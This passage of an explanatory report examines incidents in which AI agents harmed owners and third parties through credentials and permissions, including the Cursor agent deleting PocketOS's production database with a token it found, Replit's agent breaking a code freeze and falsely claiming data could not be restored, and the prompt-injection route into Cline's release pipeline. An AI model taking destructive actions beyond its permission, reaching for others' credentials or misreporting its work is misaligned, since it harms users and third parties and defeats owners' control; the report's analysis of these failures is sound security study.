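MJ Rathbun wrote under its own name on a page that described it as an AI, but an assistant connected to its owner's email doesn't give readers that warning. In August 2026, people in a private San Francisco test of Instinct, a personal assistant developed by Spear Street Technology, complained that it had sent emails without their consent. *Instinct AI Assistant Sends Unauthorized Emails and Accesses User Data*, an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, adds that the assistant kept accessing inboxes after testers had revoked its permission.

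The evidence is thin. The OECD's summary, which an AI system wrote from press coverage, includes the testers' complaints but no response from the company. It also omits the emails' contents and recipients. The monitor classed the case as a hazard, meaning harm was plausible, rather than an incident, because nobody had documented any harm.

If the complaints are accurate, though, a sandbox would have made little difference, because the assistant needed access to the inbox to do its job. The inbox also contains messages from other people. Someone who writes to a tester about an illness or a debt has not agreed to let an assistant read the message, and has no way to find out that one does.

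The second complaint is more troubling than the first because an owner who notices a bad email normally expects to prevent another by disconnecting the assistant. If access continues after the owner revokes it, noticing the mistake in time no longer limits the damage. The summary does not give the cause, which could have been a fault in the assistant, a delay in the email service or a copy of the messages already stored by the company. The testers also worried about how long the company kept their data, which disconnecting the inbox would not fix.

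### When a person carries out the mistake

In both cases the agent performed the harmful act itself, by publishing or sending something. An agent can also cause harm when a person believes its output and acts on it with their own authority. Limiting what the agent can do helps much less against this kind of harm.

Shambaugh experienced this second kind of harm within days of the first. The technology site Ars Technica covered his story and printed quotations, attributed to his blog, that he had never written. His blog blocks AI systems from reading it, and he guessed that someone at Ars had asked a chatbot for quotes and that it had made them up when it couldn't open the page. Ars admitted that AI had fabricated the quotes, the reporter apologized, and the site retracted the article. The AI tool didn't need permission to publish because the reporter and editors had it. This case belongs in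 the first row of the table above, because even a program with no outside connection can produce a false sentence that a person then prints.

The correction worked comparatively well here because readers knew which publication to blame and the publication had a reputation to protect. Shambaugh contrasts this with the anonymous agent, whose owner had much less to lose. Legal responsibility for what an agent publishes is a separate question, as is how to find an owner who stays hidden.

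A case at Meta in March 2026 involved both kinds of harm. An engineer asked a technical question on an internal company forum, and a colleague used an internal AI agent to analyze it. The agent posted a wrong answer on the forum without the colleague's approval. An employee followed it and gave unauthorized staff access to sensitive company and user data. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1471* (2026) says the access lasted nearly two hours, while ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* says it lasted more than two. Both rely on earlier reporting by The Information.

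Meta rated the incident "Sev 1", the second-highest level on its internal scale. It confirmed the incident but told The Guardian that "no user data was mishandled". That could be true if nobody copied or misused the data during the two hours when people could open it. The users, who are the third parties here, have only Meta's word that nobody did. Meta has not published how many users' data was exposed or how it checked for mishandling.

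Nik Kairinos, who runs the AI safety company RAIDS AI and so has a commercial interest in the subject, told ITPro that the agent needed no special access to do this damage, only a person who believed what it wrote. That fairly describes the second half of the incident. The agent apparently could not open the data itself, but the employee who followed its advice could. An owner who judges what an agent can damage by listing its credentials will miss this risk, because the list leaves out everyone who might follow the agent's instructions.

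The first half was a permission problem like MJ Rathbun's. The colleague had asked for an analysis, and the agent was able to post one where others would see it. If the agent had shown its answer only to the colleague, an engineer could have spotted the error. But the colleague might also have found the answer convincing and pasted it into the forum by hand, exposing the data just as much.

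## How does a credential carry a mistake into other people's data?

At Meta, the data became accessible only after a person followed the agent's advice. An agent that can read a credential can use it to change a live system without anyone's help, even when its owner has asked it to work only on a test copy.

Companies often keep staging and production with the same cloud provider. The provider checks whether a request's credential permits the action, but it can't tell whether the owner meant the agent to stay in staging. An agent given a task in staging can therefore act on production if it finds a credential that permits it, even one the owner has forgotten about.

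### Scope, lifetime and attribution

A credential's scope can be narrow in one respect and wide in another. A key that works only in production can't access staging, but it may still be able to delete everything in production.

A credential's lifetime is how long it works before it expires or someone cancels it. The security company Trail of Bits contrasts two common kinds of credential in *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025). OAuth, a method for granting a program access without giving it a password, can supply short-term credentials with a limited scope. Many services instead require an API key, a string that a program presents with each request and that usually works for a long time. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding exposed secrets, retested a set of leaked credentials that had worked in 2022. More than 64% of them still worked in January 2026, according to its report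 *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026).

Attribution means recording who used a credential and on whose authority. If an agent uses its owner's key, the service's records normally show only the owner. A service that can't distinguish an agent from its owner can't apply stricter rules to the agent, though better attribution alone would not prevent a mistake.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS is a small American company that makes software car rental businesses use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, its founder, Jer Crane, describes how an agent deleted the company's live database on the afternoon of Friday, April 24, 2026.

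The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. During routine work in staging, it hit a credential mismatch: its login details were not the ones the system expected. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's cloud provider, Railway, though nobody had asked it to delete anything.

To do that, the agent needed a token, and it found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses for PocketOS's services and did not know that it could also delete storage. The agent sent Railway a single request. Railway did not ask for confirmation, and nine seconds later the production database was gone, along with the backups stored in the same volume. The newest backup that PocketOS could still reach was three months old.

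On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect their cars, and the rental businesses had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the businesses reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. PocketOS restored the old backup so the businesses could use the software again, but three months of reservations and new sign-ups were missing. Some of PocketOS's newest customers were still paying for accounts that no longer existed.

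The rental businesses had chosen PocketOS but not its agent, and the people collecting cars may never have heard of PocketOS or the agent. Crane doesn't give a number for either group, and the news coverage of the harm to them relies on his account.

Sources differ on the date, but Friday, April 24, is well supported. Crane wrote on Saturday that the deletion happened "yesterday afternoon" and that April 23 was the day before it. The AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* page also gives April 24. A news report in the same database gives "Friday, April 25", but April 25 was a Saturday. In the ABC News article *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, Leib (2026) describes Sunday as the day after the incident, apparently counting from Crane's post.

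The length of the outage is less certain. Euronews' *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026) reports an outage of more than 30 hours, and the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* puts it at 30 hours. In Crane's post, however, 30 hours is how long Railway had gone after the deletion without being able to say whether it could recover the data. The rental businesses were already using the restored software by then, so the complete outage may have been shorter. The gap in their records lasted until Railway recovered the data, which Crane announced on Sunday.

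Railway still had the missing data. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, on the company's blog, Mahmoud Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps disaster backups at another site whether or not customers set up their own, and reports that PocketOS got all its data back. According to Crane, this took 30 minutes once Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, stepped in. But Crane had first alerted Cooper publicly within ten minutes of the deletion, so most of the delay came before the repair began. Recovering the data could not undo the disruption to the rental businesses on Saturday morning.

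### What each party called the cause

Crane blamed both Cursor and Railway. Cursor advertised guardrails against destroying production systems, and he had paid for what he considered the best model available and written safety rules into the project. He thought Railway's failures were arguably worse, because it let a single request delete a live database, stored backups beside the data, and issued tokens with far too many permissions.

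When critics said PocketOS had given the agent too much access, Crane answered, "Didn't give it access, it found it", according to Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds*. A token works for any program that can read it, so Railway could not tell whether the agent had been given the token or had found it. But Crane's reply shows how an owner can overlook a credential. He was thinking of what he had given the agent, and the token was in a file he had no reason to connect with the task.

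Cooper described the cause to ABC News as a "rogue customer AI" with a fully permissioned token. It had used an older route into Railway's system that let programs delete volumes without the usual 48-hour delay, which gave people using Railway's website time to undo a deletion. Railway extended the delay to programs within days of the incident.

Railway's staff already knew about the difference. Another customer had lost a volume on April 13, eleven days before PocketOS did. In the support thread, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee explained that the 48-hour window applied only to deletions made through the website. The documentation said so too, but customers who hadn't read it were still at risk.

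Railway and Crane also disagree about whether he could have chosen a safer token. Crane says that every Railway token could in effect do anything and that customers had been asking for narrower ones for years. Abdelwahab says customers could limit a token to one workspace, one project, or one environment within a project, such as staging. He concedes that the setup process did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest option gave a token more access than the work required.

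Both may be partly right. The limits Abdelwahab describes restrict where these tokens work, while Crane wanted one that could only change web addresses. If Crane needed to change addresses in production, a token confined to production could still have deleted the database there. A token confined to staging would probably have protected the production database, unless staging and production shared the volume. The agent later wrote that it had not checked whether they did, and neither Crane nor Abdelwahab settles the question.

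Leib asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment but reported no answer from either, so the explanation of what went wrong inside Cursor comes from Crane and from the agent's "confession", which Crane published. When asked why it had deleted the data, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked, and had broken every principle it had been given.

The agent's explanation is weak evidence of why it acted, because a model composes such an explanation afterward and tends to agree with an accusation. The explanation does show that the agent had been given safety rules, since it quotes one. But that rule prohibited destructive commands in git, the program that keeps a project's history, and didn't explicitly cover cloud storage, so even an obedient agent might not have applied it to a Railway volume.

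Anthropic had seen a similar tendency in testing. It judged Opus 4.6 well aligned overall but recorded an increase in "overly agentic behavior" when the model operated a computer. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* quotes Anthropic as observing "aggressive acquisition of authentication tokens" during internal use. In one case, according to The American Bazaar, the model used a GitHub token that belonged to someone else. An agent that looks for another credential when the first one fails is therefore a foreseeable problem, even if an uncommon one.

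*Claude-Powered Cursor AI Agent Deletes an Entire Company Database in 9 Seconds* (Willing, 2026) quotes a less partisan explanation from the consultant Sam Newman. He pointed to credentials that were too broad, lasted too long and were stored on disk, combined with an agent that did something unexpected. He added that a person making the same mistakes would have been slower and might have noticed partway through. His explanation fits the evidence best because it includes PocketOS's part as well as the vendors'. The agent made a mistake, but it could do so much damage only because it had access to the token, the token allowed it to delete storage, and Railway carried out the deletion at once.

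### Replit's shared database

Nine months earlier, in July 2025, another agent had deleted live data without having to look for a credential. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, had been building an app with Replit for nine days when Replit's agent deleted a database with 1,206 records on executives and at least 1,196 on companies, according to SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*.

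Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the system, and had repeated his instructions eleven times in capital letters. The agent ran the command anyway after its queries came back empty. It could reach live data because Replit then used a single database for previews, testing and production, though Lemkin had assumed that production data was kept separate. The freeze was only a written instruction to the agent, and Lemkin found no way to enforce it on the platform.

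The agent then told Lemkin he could not restore the data. This was false, and Fortune reported at the time that he recovered it himself. If he had believed the agent, he might have given up on data he could still save. Crane also spent a weekend thinking three months of data might be lost, but he based this on Railway's documentation and its staff's uncertainty rather than on an agent's claim.

The harm to outsiders seems to have been small. The records described real people and companies, but the app was only a demonstration, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*. An executive whose entry disappeared from it would probably never have noticed. Lemkin put his own loss at about 100 hours of work. The same deletion in a finished product could have resembled the one at PocketOS, and launching the app would not have added a technical barrier to stop the agent.

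Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation, according to NDTV (2025). Within days the company began separating development databases from production ones. *Development and production*, part of Replit's current manual, says a published app gets its own production database.

### The DataTalks.Club deletion

The third case happened on the night of February 26, 2026, though it is often dated to March, when the press reported it. Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which offers data engineering courses and has more than 100,000 learners, according to Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*. He was using Claude Code to move a different website to Amazon's cloud service, AWS, when the agent deleted the course platform, which held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries.

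Grigorev published a detailed account, *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, under the name alexeyondata. He managed his cloud systems with Terraform, which creates and deletes infrastructure from a written description and records what it has built in a state file. To save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, he added the new website to the setup that ran the course platform, against the agent's advice to keep them separate.

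He had also changed computers and left the state file on the old one, so Terraform began building everything again as if nothing existed. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources, stopped the process, and asked the agent to delete only the duplicates. While it worked, he copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer so the agent could compare the two.

The agent unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the real course platform. It then proposed letting Terraform delete everything in the state file, since Terraform had created the duplicates. Grigorev had not noticed the switch. The proposal seemed logical to him, and he did not stop the agent. Terraform deleted the live database, the servers and the automatic backups.

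AWS found a backup that Grigorev could not see in his own account and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. But for about a day, learners could not use the platform, and some were finishing the last modules of a course. The largest table he mentions had 1,943,200 rows. The OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* describes the data as lost and does not mention that he got it back.

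Fortune (2026) traced the deletion to a small setup mistake on a new laptop. The mistake explains the duplicates, but Grigorev could have deleted them without touching the course platform. He blamed himself for letting the agent run Terraform and for never fully testing whether he could restore his backups. His account is persuasive because it includes embarrassing choices, such as ignoring good advice from the agent that later deleted his database.

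### What the three deletions have in common

In all three safety failures, an agent doing development or cleanup work could delete live data, and nothing outside the agent stopped it. Each agent also acted on a false assumption about the system. Cursor's agent treated a production volume as part of staging, Replit's took empty query results to mean the database was empty, and Claude Code used a list of real infrastructure as if it contained only duplicates.

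The owners had given different instructions. Crane had general safety rules, Lemkin had explicitly forbidden changes, and Grigorev had watched the agent propose the deletion and let it continue. Stricter wording would not have helped Lemkin, and a request for approval did not help Grigorev because he misunderstood what he was approving.

All three recovered their data, but none had been counting on the method that worked. Railway and AWS had copies that their customers couldn't see, and Replit had a restore function that its own agent had said would not work. An owner can't assume that such a copy will exist. Prisma's *Stop your AI agent dropping your database* describes another case, in which an agent was asked to add one field to a database and deleted 87 tables because a settings file pointed to production. Prisma, which makes database software, notes that agents often bypass warnings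 that would keep them from finishing a task.

### Four classes of failure

A paper from November 2026 offers a more general way to sort these problems. Ganesan (2026), in *Agent Authenticator*, examines five sets of incidents and exploits involving the credentials of agents or developers, including a worm that spread with stolen publishing tokens. He identifies four recurring failures:

- **Secrets the agent can read.** The agent, the programs it starts and any other code on the machine can read the credential, and it works from anywhere.
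- **Safeguards inside the agent.** The protection runs in the same process it is supposed to restrain, so whatever misleads the agent can also disable the protection.
- **Excessive scope.** The credential permits far more than the task requires and lasts far longer.
- **Missing attribution.** The service can't distinguish the agent from its owner, and no record ties an action to the person who authorized it.

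Ganesan chose his cases to illustrate different mechanisms, so they don't show how common each failure is. All of them concern attacks or weaknesses that an attacker could use, and they don't include the three deletions, though most of his classes still fit those deletions.

| Failure class | PocketOS | Replit | DataTalks.Club |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrets the agent can read | A token in an unrelated file | No stray secret, since the platform itself connected the agent to the database | The owner's access to AWS |
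| Safeguards inside the agent | Written safety rules | A written code freeze | The agent's own judgment, which the owner trusted |
| Excessive scope | A token for web addresses could delete storage | Development work could change live data | One setup controlled two projects |
| Missing attribution | Railway treated the request like one from any script | No apparent effect | No apparent effect |

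Excessive scope fits these cases most clearly, because a narrower permission would have protected the live data in every one, whatever the agent decided. Ganesan is mainly concerned with prompt injection that subverts an agent and its safeguards together, but at PocketOS and Replit the safeguards inside the agent failed simply because the agent itself made a bad decision.

Attribution mattered least, because all three owners knew almost immediately which agent had deleted the data. At PocketOS, a service that could recognize an agent could have asked Crane to confirm the deletion, but delaying every deletion would have protected him without any need to identify the agent. Missing attribution matters more when the affected person is a stranger who has to find out whose agent it was, as Shambaugh did.

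### How common are exposed and long-lived keys?

Ganesan supports his argument with figures from two earlier studies. The first concerns the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting language models to outside tools and data. An MCP server is a program that gives an agent access to a particular service, such as a database or a code host. Ganesan reports that 88% of 5,205 open-source servers require credentials, 53% rely on static keys or tokens, and only 8.5% use OAuth.

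Those numbers come from *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025), a study by Astrix, which sells credential management for agents. Astrix collected the README files of projects on GitHub and had a language model classify them. It did not examine the code or observe anyone using the servers. Astrix downloaded 5,205 README files but reports that 30% of the projects were not real MCP servers, which would leave roughly 3,600.

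The model could not identify the credential type for 26.4% of the servers, and Skverer acknowledges that it probably misjudged some of the 88% as well. If the categories don't overlap, static keys account for about 86% of the servers whose credential type the model could identify (53 out of 61.5 percentage points). The exact share is uncertain, but static keys were clearly far more common than OAuth in these instructions. A static key can still have a narrow scope, so the study is better evidence of how long credentials last than of what they permit.

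GitGuardian's March 2026 report found 28.65 million new secrets in code published on GitHub during 2025, 34% more than the year before. The number of secrets for AI services rose 81%, to about 1.28 million, but that was only 4.5% of the total.

The number of public commits, which are saved sets of changes to a project, rose by 43%, while the number of secrets per commit fell by about 6%. The growth in the total therefore does not mean that developers became more careless. Commits made with Claude Code leaked secrets at a rate of 3.2%, compared with 1.5% for all public commits. GitGuardian warns against blaming the tool alone, since a developer decides what to publish. People who use Claude Code may also be working on newer projects that need more keys.

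GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl Report 2026* (2026) also identifies 24,008 secrets in configuration files for MCP, including 2,117 (8.8%) that GitGuardian confirmed were valid. Logins for PostgreSQL, a widely used database program, made up 14%. The report's text applies that share to all the leaked secrets, but its chart covers only the valid ones. If the share applies only to valid secrets, about 300 PostgreSQL logins still worked. Each could expose any customer records in its database, although GitGuardian does not say how many of the databases held such records.

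These counts cover secrets that anyone could find online, whereas the PocketOS token was in a file on a user's machine. A worm that stole credentials in November 2025 gives a better indication of what an agent might find there. GitGuardian analyzed data from 6,943 infected machines and found 33,185 different secrets, nearly five per machine. However, 59% of those machines were automated systems that build and test software, so the average for a developer's laptop could be quite different.

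## What happens when an agent works inside a release pipeline?

A release pipeline holds credentials because package registries accept new versions only from authorized publishers. Pipeline owners now also run AI agents in the same automation, often for chores unrelated to publishing. In December 2025, Cline, which makes an open-source coding agent, added an AI helper to sort its bug reports. Two months later, somebody used one of Cline's publishing credentials to release a version of the coding agent that installed a second program on users' machines.

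### A chore next to the publishing credentials

Suppose the recipe program from the first section has become popular, and its developer now gets twenty bug reports a week. The developer sets up an agent to read each new issue, label it and ask for missing details. The worst outcome seems to be a wrong label.

On GitHub, such a helper usually runs in GitHub Actions, the service that also runs many projects' release pipelines. When something happens in a repository, such as a stranger opening an issue, GitHub starts a machine that carries out the job the owner has described. Depending on the settings, the machine may receive the project's files, a GitHub credential, cloud credentials, tokens for publishing packages and keys for outside services, according to Microsoft security researchers who studied these systems in 2026.

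An ordinary job follows a fixed script, so the wording of a bug report normally doesn't change what the job does. An agent decides what to do after reading the report, so the stranger who wrote it can try to influence that decision by putting instructions in the text, which is called prompt injection. If the sorting job shares credentials, files or a machine with the publishing job, the stranger may be able to change the next release too. Everyone who updates the recipe program would then install whatever the stranger had added.

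*GitInject* (2026), a study of attacks on agents in pipelines, uses Willison's term "lethal trifecta" for the dangerous combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. An agent that sorts bug reports can't avoid untrusted content, because strangers write the reports, and it usually needs to communicate with the outside to reply to them. The easiest part for its owner to remove is therefore its access to private data, including credentials.

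The arrangement is common. According to *GitInject*, thousands of public repositories use configurations like those it tested. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (2026) examined 1,033 ready-made components that add AI to pipelines, for jobs ranging from sorting issues to helping with releases. Neither number measures how many projects an attacker could break into, because that depends on what each owner has connected.

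### Cline's helper

On December 21, 2025, Cline's maintainers added an AI agent that ran on Anthropic's Claude. According to *Clinejection*, by the security researcher Adnan Khan, the agent was meant to save the maintainers from writing the first reply to each issue. Anyone with a GitHub account could trigger it by opening an issue. This made Cline vulnerable because the agent read strangers' text in an environment connected to the jobs that held Cline's publishing credentials.

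The helper directly received only a GitHub credential with restricted permissions and a key for Anthropic's service. A maintainer who checked only these would have found nothing that could publish software. The powerful tokens at Cline belonged to a different job, whereas the agent at PocketOS found a powerful token in a file it could read.

That job published Cline's "nightly" releases, test versions that come out every night. Khan found that someone who stole a nightly token could publish to all users, not only to those who had chosen to try unfinished software. The two stores that carry Cline's extension for code editors tied each token to the publisher rather than to a single product. On npm, the nightly and ordinary versions belonged to the same package.

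Khan reported the problem privately on January 1, 2026, through GitHub and by email. Three more attempts to reach the company, the last on February 7, produced only a ticket number. Khan published the details on February 9, and Cline removed the helper that day, 39 days after the first report.

By publishing the details of an unrepaired weakness, Khan risked informing attackers, but someone may already have gained access to Cline's systems. Khan had noticed odd failures in Cline's nightly publishing between January 31 and February 3. They looked like traces of a tool Khan had released for testing such systems. On February 10 an anonymous correspondent wrote to Khan, claiming to have working credentials for npm and one of the extension stores. Khan forwarded the claim to Cline.

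### The wrong token

Cline answered on February 11 that it had replaced all its publishing credentials. "Any previously issued tokens are revoked and no longer valid," it wrote. It said it had also audited every release from the period when the helper was running, including 41 versions on npm, and found no unauthorized releases. It concluded that users did not need to do anything.

The audit covered whether anyone had misused the credentials by February 9, not whether the old credentials still worked. One of them did, because Cline had deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active.

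At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on February 17, somebody used that token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. According to Cline's advisory in the OSV vulnerability database, *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script* (2026), the intruder had added one instruction to the file that describes the package, so that anyone installing this version also installed OpenClaw, the assistant described earlier. The rest of the package, including the program itself, was identical to the previous release, 2.2.3. Cline's extensions for code editors were unaffected.

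Cline released a corrected version at 11:23 a.m., after the bad one had been current for about eight hours. Seven minutes later, it marked the bad version as deprecated, npm's label for a version that people should no longer use.

Outsiders noticed much sooner. Likhith (2026), in *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected*, reports that monitoring by StepSecurity, which sells pipeline protection, flagged the release after 14 minutes. Cline's earlier releases had come from its automated pipeline, but this one came from an ordinary user account and lacked the usual record of where it had been built. Both were good warning signs, but most people who install a package never check for them, and npm kept offering the version until Cline acted.

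Cline had told Khan that its production releases required a maintainer's approval, which reduced the exposure. That requirement applied to releases that went through the pipeline, but someone with the token could publish to npm directly, without giving a maintainer a chance to object.

On February 9 Cline removed its AI helpers for issues and pull requests, tightened the jobs that handle publishing credentials, and replaced those credentials except for one token it had missed. After the unauthorized release, it revoked that token and moved npm publishing to short-term credentials. *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* (Plate, 2026), written for the security company Endor Labs, found signs that Cline had already set up this safer method but had not closed the old route, and the safer method gives little protection while a long-lived token still works.

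Cline told Khan afterward that its response time had been "unacceptable," conceded that Khan had been right to doubt the credential replacement, and promised to handle security reports promptly. Cline would have found the mistake by testing whether the old token still worked. Testers of the Instinct assistant later complained of a similar failure to withdraw access.

### How certain is the agent's part?

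Accounts of the incident usually say the attacker got in through the helper. AI Incident Database's *Cline CLI* says an unknown person "reportedly exploited" the helper to obtain the credentials. The Hacker News is more definite, describing the route Khan had warned about as "exactly what happened".

Cline confirmed that the token had been exposed and that somebody used it on February 17, but the messages Khan quotes do not show how that person got it. Khan called the helper the "most obvious path" for the suspicious activity around the start of February but was not sure, and only presumed that the February 17 intruder had exploited the same weakness. Nobody has publicly identified the intruder or established a motive.

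The helper is still the most likely explanation. It was open to strangers for 50 days, Khan had shown in a copy of the repository that they could misuse it, and the token was among the credentials he had identified as exposed. Either way, an attacker caused the incident, so it was not a safety failure. But an owner deciding whether to let an agent sort bug reports should allow for attackers too, because the job means reading whatever strangers send.

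### Why this counts as harm

StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads of the bad version, about what one would expect from Cline's usual download rate. By Plate's figures, npm recorded 418,545 downloads of Cline over the 30 days ending on February 17, an average of nearly 14,000 a day, or about 4,650 every eight hours. The intruder didn't have to persuade anyone to install anything, because people were already installing and updating Cline.

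The number of people affected is unknown and probably lower than the number of downloads, because automated systems also download packages, sometimes repeatedly. The Hacker News reported that Microsoft's threat researchers saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day, which is independent evidence that at least some of the installations worked.

Plate and Likhith disagree about how much damage this did. Plate considers the impact low and thinks the attack had "more the character of a prank". OpenClaw is a legitimate program, and installing it this way did not start the gateway that connects it to accounts and tools. Plate sees no need for users to replace their passwords or keys. Likhith says secretly installing OpenClaw is particularly dangerous because it has broad access to the machine, and describes the gateway as a lasting foothold for an attacker.

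Plate's argument is stronger, because the added instruction only installed OpenClaw, whereas Likhith describes what OpenClaw can do once somebody has set it up. Nobody has reported that the intruder used any of the installed copies to steal data or control a machine. The official advisory rates the severity as low.

OSV nonetheless lists the same release as a package containing malicious code. This is compatible with the other classification, which describes how much damage the release did. OSV's classification reflects that a stranger had altered the package to do something its users had not agreed to.

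OpenClaw has a good reputation, but people who asked for Cline hadn't agreed to install it. Someone who installs OpenClaw deliberately can read its security guidance and decide which accounts to connect, whereas these people got a second agent on their computers without being told, from someone whose identity and intentions they couldn't check. They then had to find out whether they had installed the bad version, remove OpenClaw, and decide whether to trust the next update. The harm to each person was small, perhaps half an hour's work and some worry, but it fell on third parties who had no say in how Cline sorted its bug reports.

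The harm in this case was an unwanted program that came with some 4,000 downloads. The intruder did not alter the editor extensions. Some descriptions make the case sound far larger because they focus on what the stolen credentials allowed. Khan fairly warned that such credentials could put malicious software on millions of developers' computers, and Cline had recently celebrated five million installations.

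### Weaknesses at the large vendors

Research published in 2026 by several groups showed that agents from the largest vendors could expose a pipeline's secrets after reading untrusted text. These findings make it harder to blame the Cline incident on a small company's careless configuration.

The researcher Aonan Guan demonstrated this with tools from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft's GitHub, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*. Microsoft's threat researchers found another case in Claude Code's GitHub Action, the component that runs Anthropic's agent in a pipeline. Anthropic had isolated one of the agent's tools from the pipeline's secrets, but another could still access them.

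Elad Meged of the security company Novee tested agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and presented the results at the Black Hat security conference in August. Witts (2026) reports in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* that Meged ran each agent in its vendor's own repository with the default settings, so the vendors could not blame a user's configuration. He found the same kind of error in all three. One part of the system marked something as safe, and a later part with more authority relied on that mark.

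Attempts to make models reject malicious instructions have not worked well so far. The Next Web cites a January 2026 review of 78 studies in which every coding agent tested was vulnerable to prompt injection. Attackers who adapted to the defenses succeeded more than 85% of the time. Those rates come from tests, and newer models may resist better, but an agent that reads hundreds of strangers' messages gives an attacker many chances.

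Researchers demonstrated all of these weaknesses by obtaining secrets in their own laboratories or from the vendors' repositories, and then reported them. None of the published accounts identifies a third party who lost data or received altered software through these flaws.

Microsoft's researchers began their work after seeing real attempts to hide instructions to agents in public repositories, aimed at tools from several vendors. In one case, an agent obeyed and prepared a harmful change to a documentation website. Microsoft believes the attacker was rehearsing, because the agent was working in a copy of a well-known project. The change would have affected visitors only if somebody had accepted and published it. The case is evidence that the attacker intended harm and that an agent could be misled, but not that visitors were harmed. Of the cases described here, only Cline's is known to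 have reached users.

### Were users told?

A software company that repairs a serious flaw normally publishes an advisory, a notice that lists the affected versions and what users should do. The flaw often also gets a CVE, an identifier in a public catalogue that automatic scanners use to find outdated software. Guan complained that Anthropic, Google and GitHub had paid for his findings without publishing advisories or assigning CVEs.

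Anthropic received Guan's report in October 2025. The company raised the report's severity rating from 9.3 to 9.4 out of 10, paid $100, and added to the security section of its documentation. GitHub first dismissed the finding about its Copilot agent as a known issue that it could not reproduce, then paid $500 in March 2026. Google paid an undisclosed amount.

Vendors responded differently to later findings. *Black Hat 2026* (Underhill, 2026) describes several of their responses, which the table lists alongside the earlier ones.

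| Finding | What the vendor changed | How users could learn of it |
|---|---|---|
| Guan, on tools from Anthropic, Google and GitHub | Anthropic expanded its security documentation | Guan's disclosures and the press, since no vendor issued an advisory |
| Novee, on Google's Gemini CLI | Google stopped trusting a project's files automatically when nobody is present | Google's advisory of April 2026 |
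| Microsoft, on Claude Code's GitHub Action | Anthropic blocked access to the sensitive files within six days | Microsoft's article |
| Novee, on Claude Code | Anthropic issued several patches, as Novee found a way around the earlier ones | Anthropic's advisory, with a CVE |
| Novee, on OpenAI's Codex | OpenAI separated the jobs in its own pipeline | A warning in OpenAI's documentation |

The complaint is therefore accurate for Guan's findings but does not describe everything the vendors did in 2026. OSV's *Gemini CLI* (2026) shows that Google gave its flaw the maximum severity, 10.0. Google noted that the flaw affected only unattended use, as The Hacker News reported, but pipelines normally run unattended. The flaw had no CVE at that point. According to the advisory, owners might also need to review their settings by hand before the repaired version would work.

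The earlier findings arguably call for different treatment. An advisory usually names a faulty version and a repaired one. Novee's findings fit that format because they concerned the software around the model, and a vendor can patch that software. A model's tendency to follow instructions in a bug report is harder to tie to a version, and the available defenses only reduce it. According to The Next Web, the industry has no settled way to disclose such problems.

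But even without a complete repair, owners who received a notice could have removed a publishing token from the job or stopped the agent from reading strangers' issues. Guan had also shown that the tools could leak credentials, and a stolen credential does the same damage whatever kind of flaw exposed it. A paragraph in the documentation mainly reaches people setting up the tool, because those who set it up months ago have no reason to reread it.

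Automatic updates solve part of this. According to GitLab's copy of Anthropic's advisory on Novee's finding, most Claude Code users who had left automatic updating on already had the fix when Anthropic published the advisory. Anthropic advised those who update by hand to install the latest version.

Many careful owners keep a pipeline on one fixed version and update it by hand, so that a bad release can't enter unnoticed. Khan recommended this to Cline's users in February, and anyone who followed the advice was safe on the morning of February 17. But an owner who does this also stays on a vulnerable version of an agent until someone tells them to update, so the owners best protected against a case like Cline's depend most on advisories.

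"Patched" also meant different things for different companies. Anthropic and Google changed programs that their users run, so updating those programs protected other people's pipelines too. OpenAI mainly changed its own repository. Underhill notes that other organizations that arrange their jobs similarly may still be exposed, and they would have to rearrange the jobs themselves.

GitHub has since built some of this separation into Agentic Workflows, a tool that lets owners describe a pipeline agent's task in plain English. It became generally available on October 28, 2026. Rojas (2026), in *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability*, lists sorting issues among the standard uses and notes that the tool is open to free accounts, so hobby projects can use it. By default the agent can only read, and a separate job with its own permissions makes any changes. InfoQ's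 *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) cautions that these protections don't cover an agent the owner has given direct write permission, or custom jobs the owner adds.

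## How can one developer's computer expose other people's systems?

People who maintain software often keep the credentials for changing or publishing it on their own computers. A thief who copies one of these credentials may not need to break into the release pipeline. A developer's laptop also gives access to systems that belong to other people, so damage from an agent can spread beyond the laptop, though owners tend to think it stops there.

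### What the machine holds

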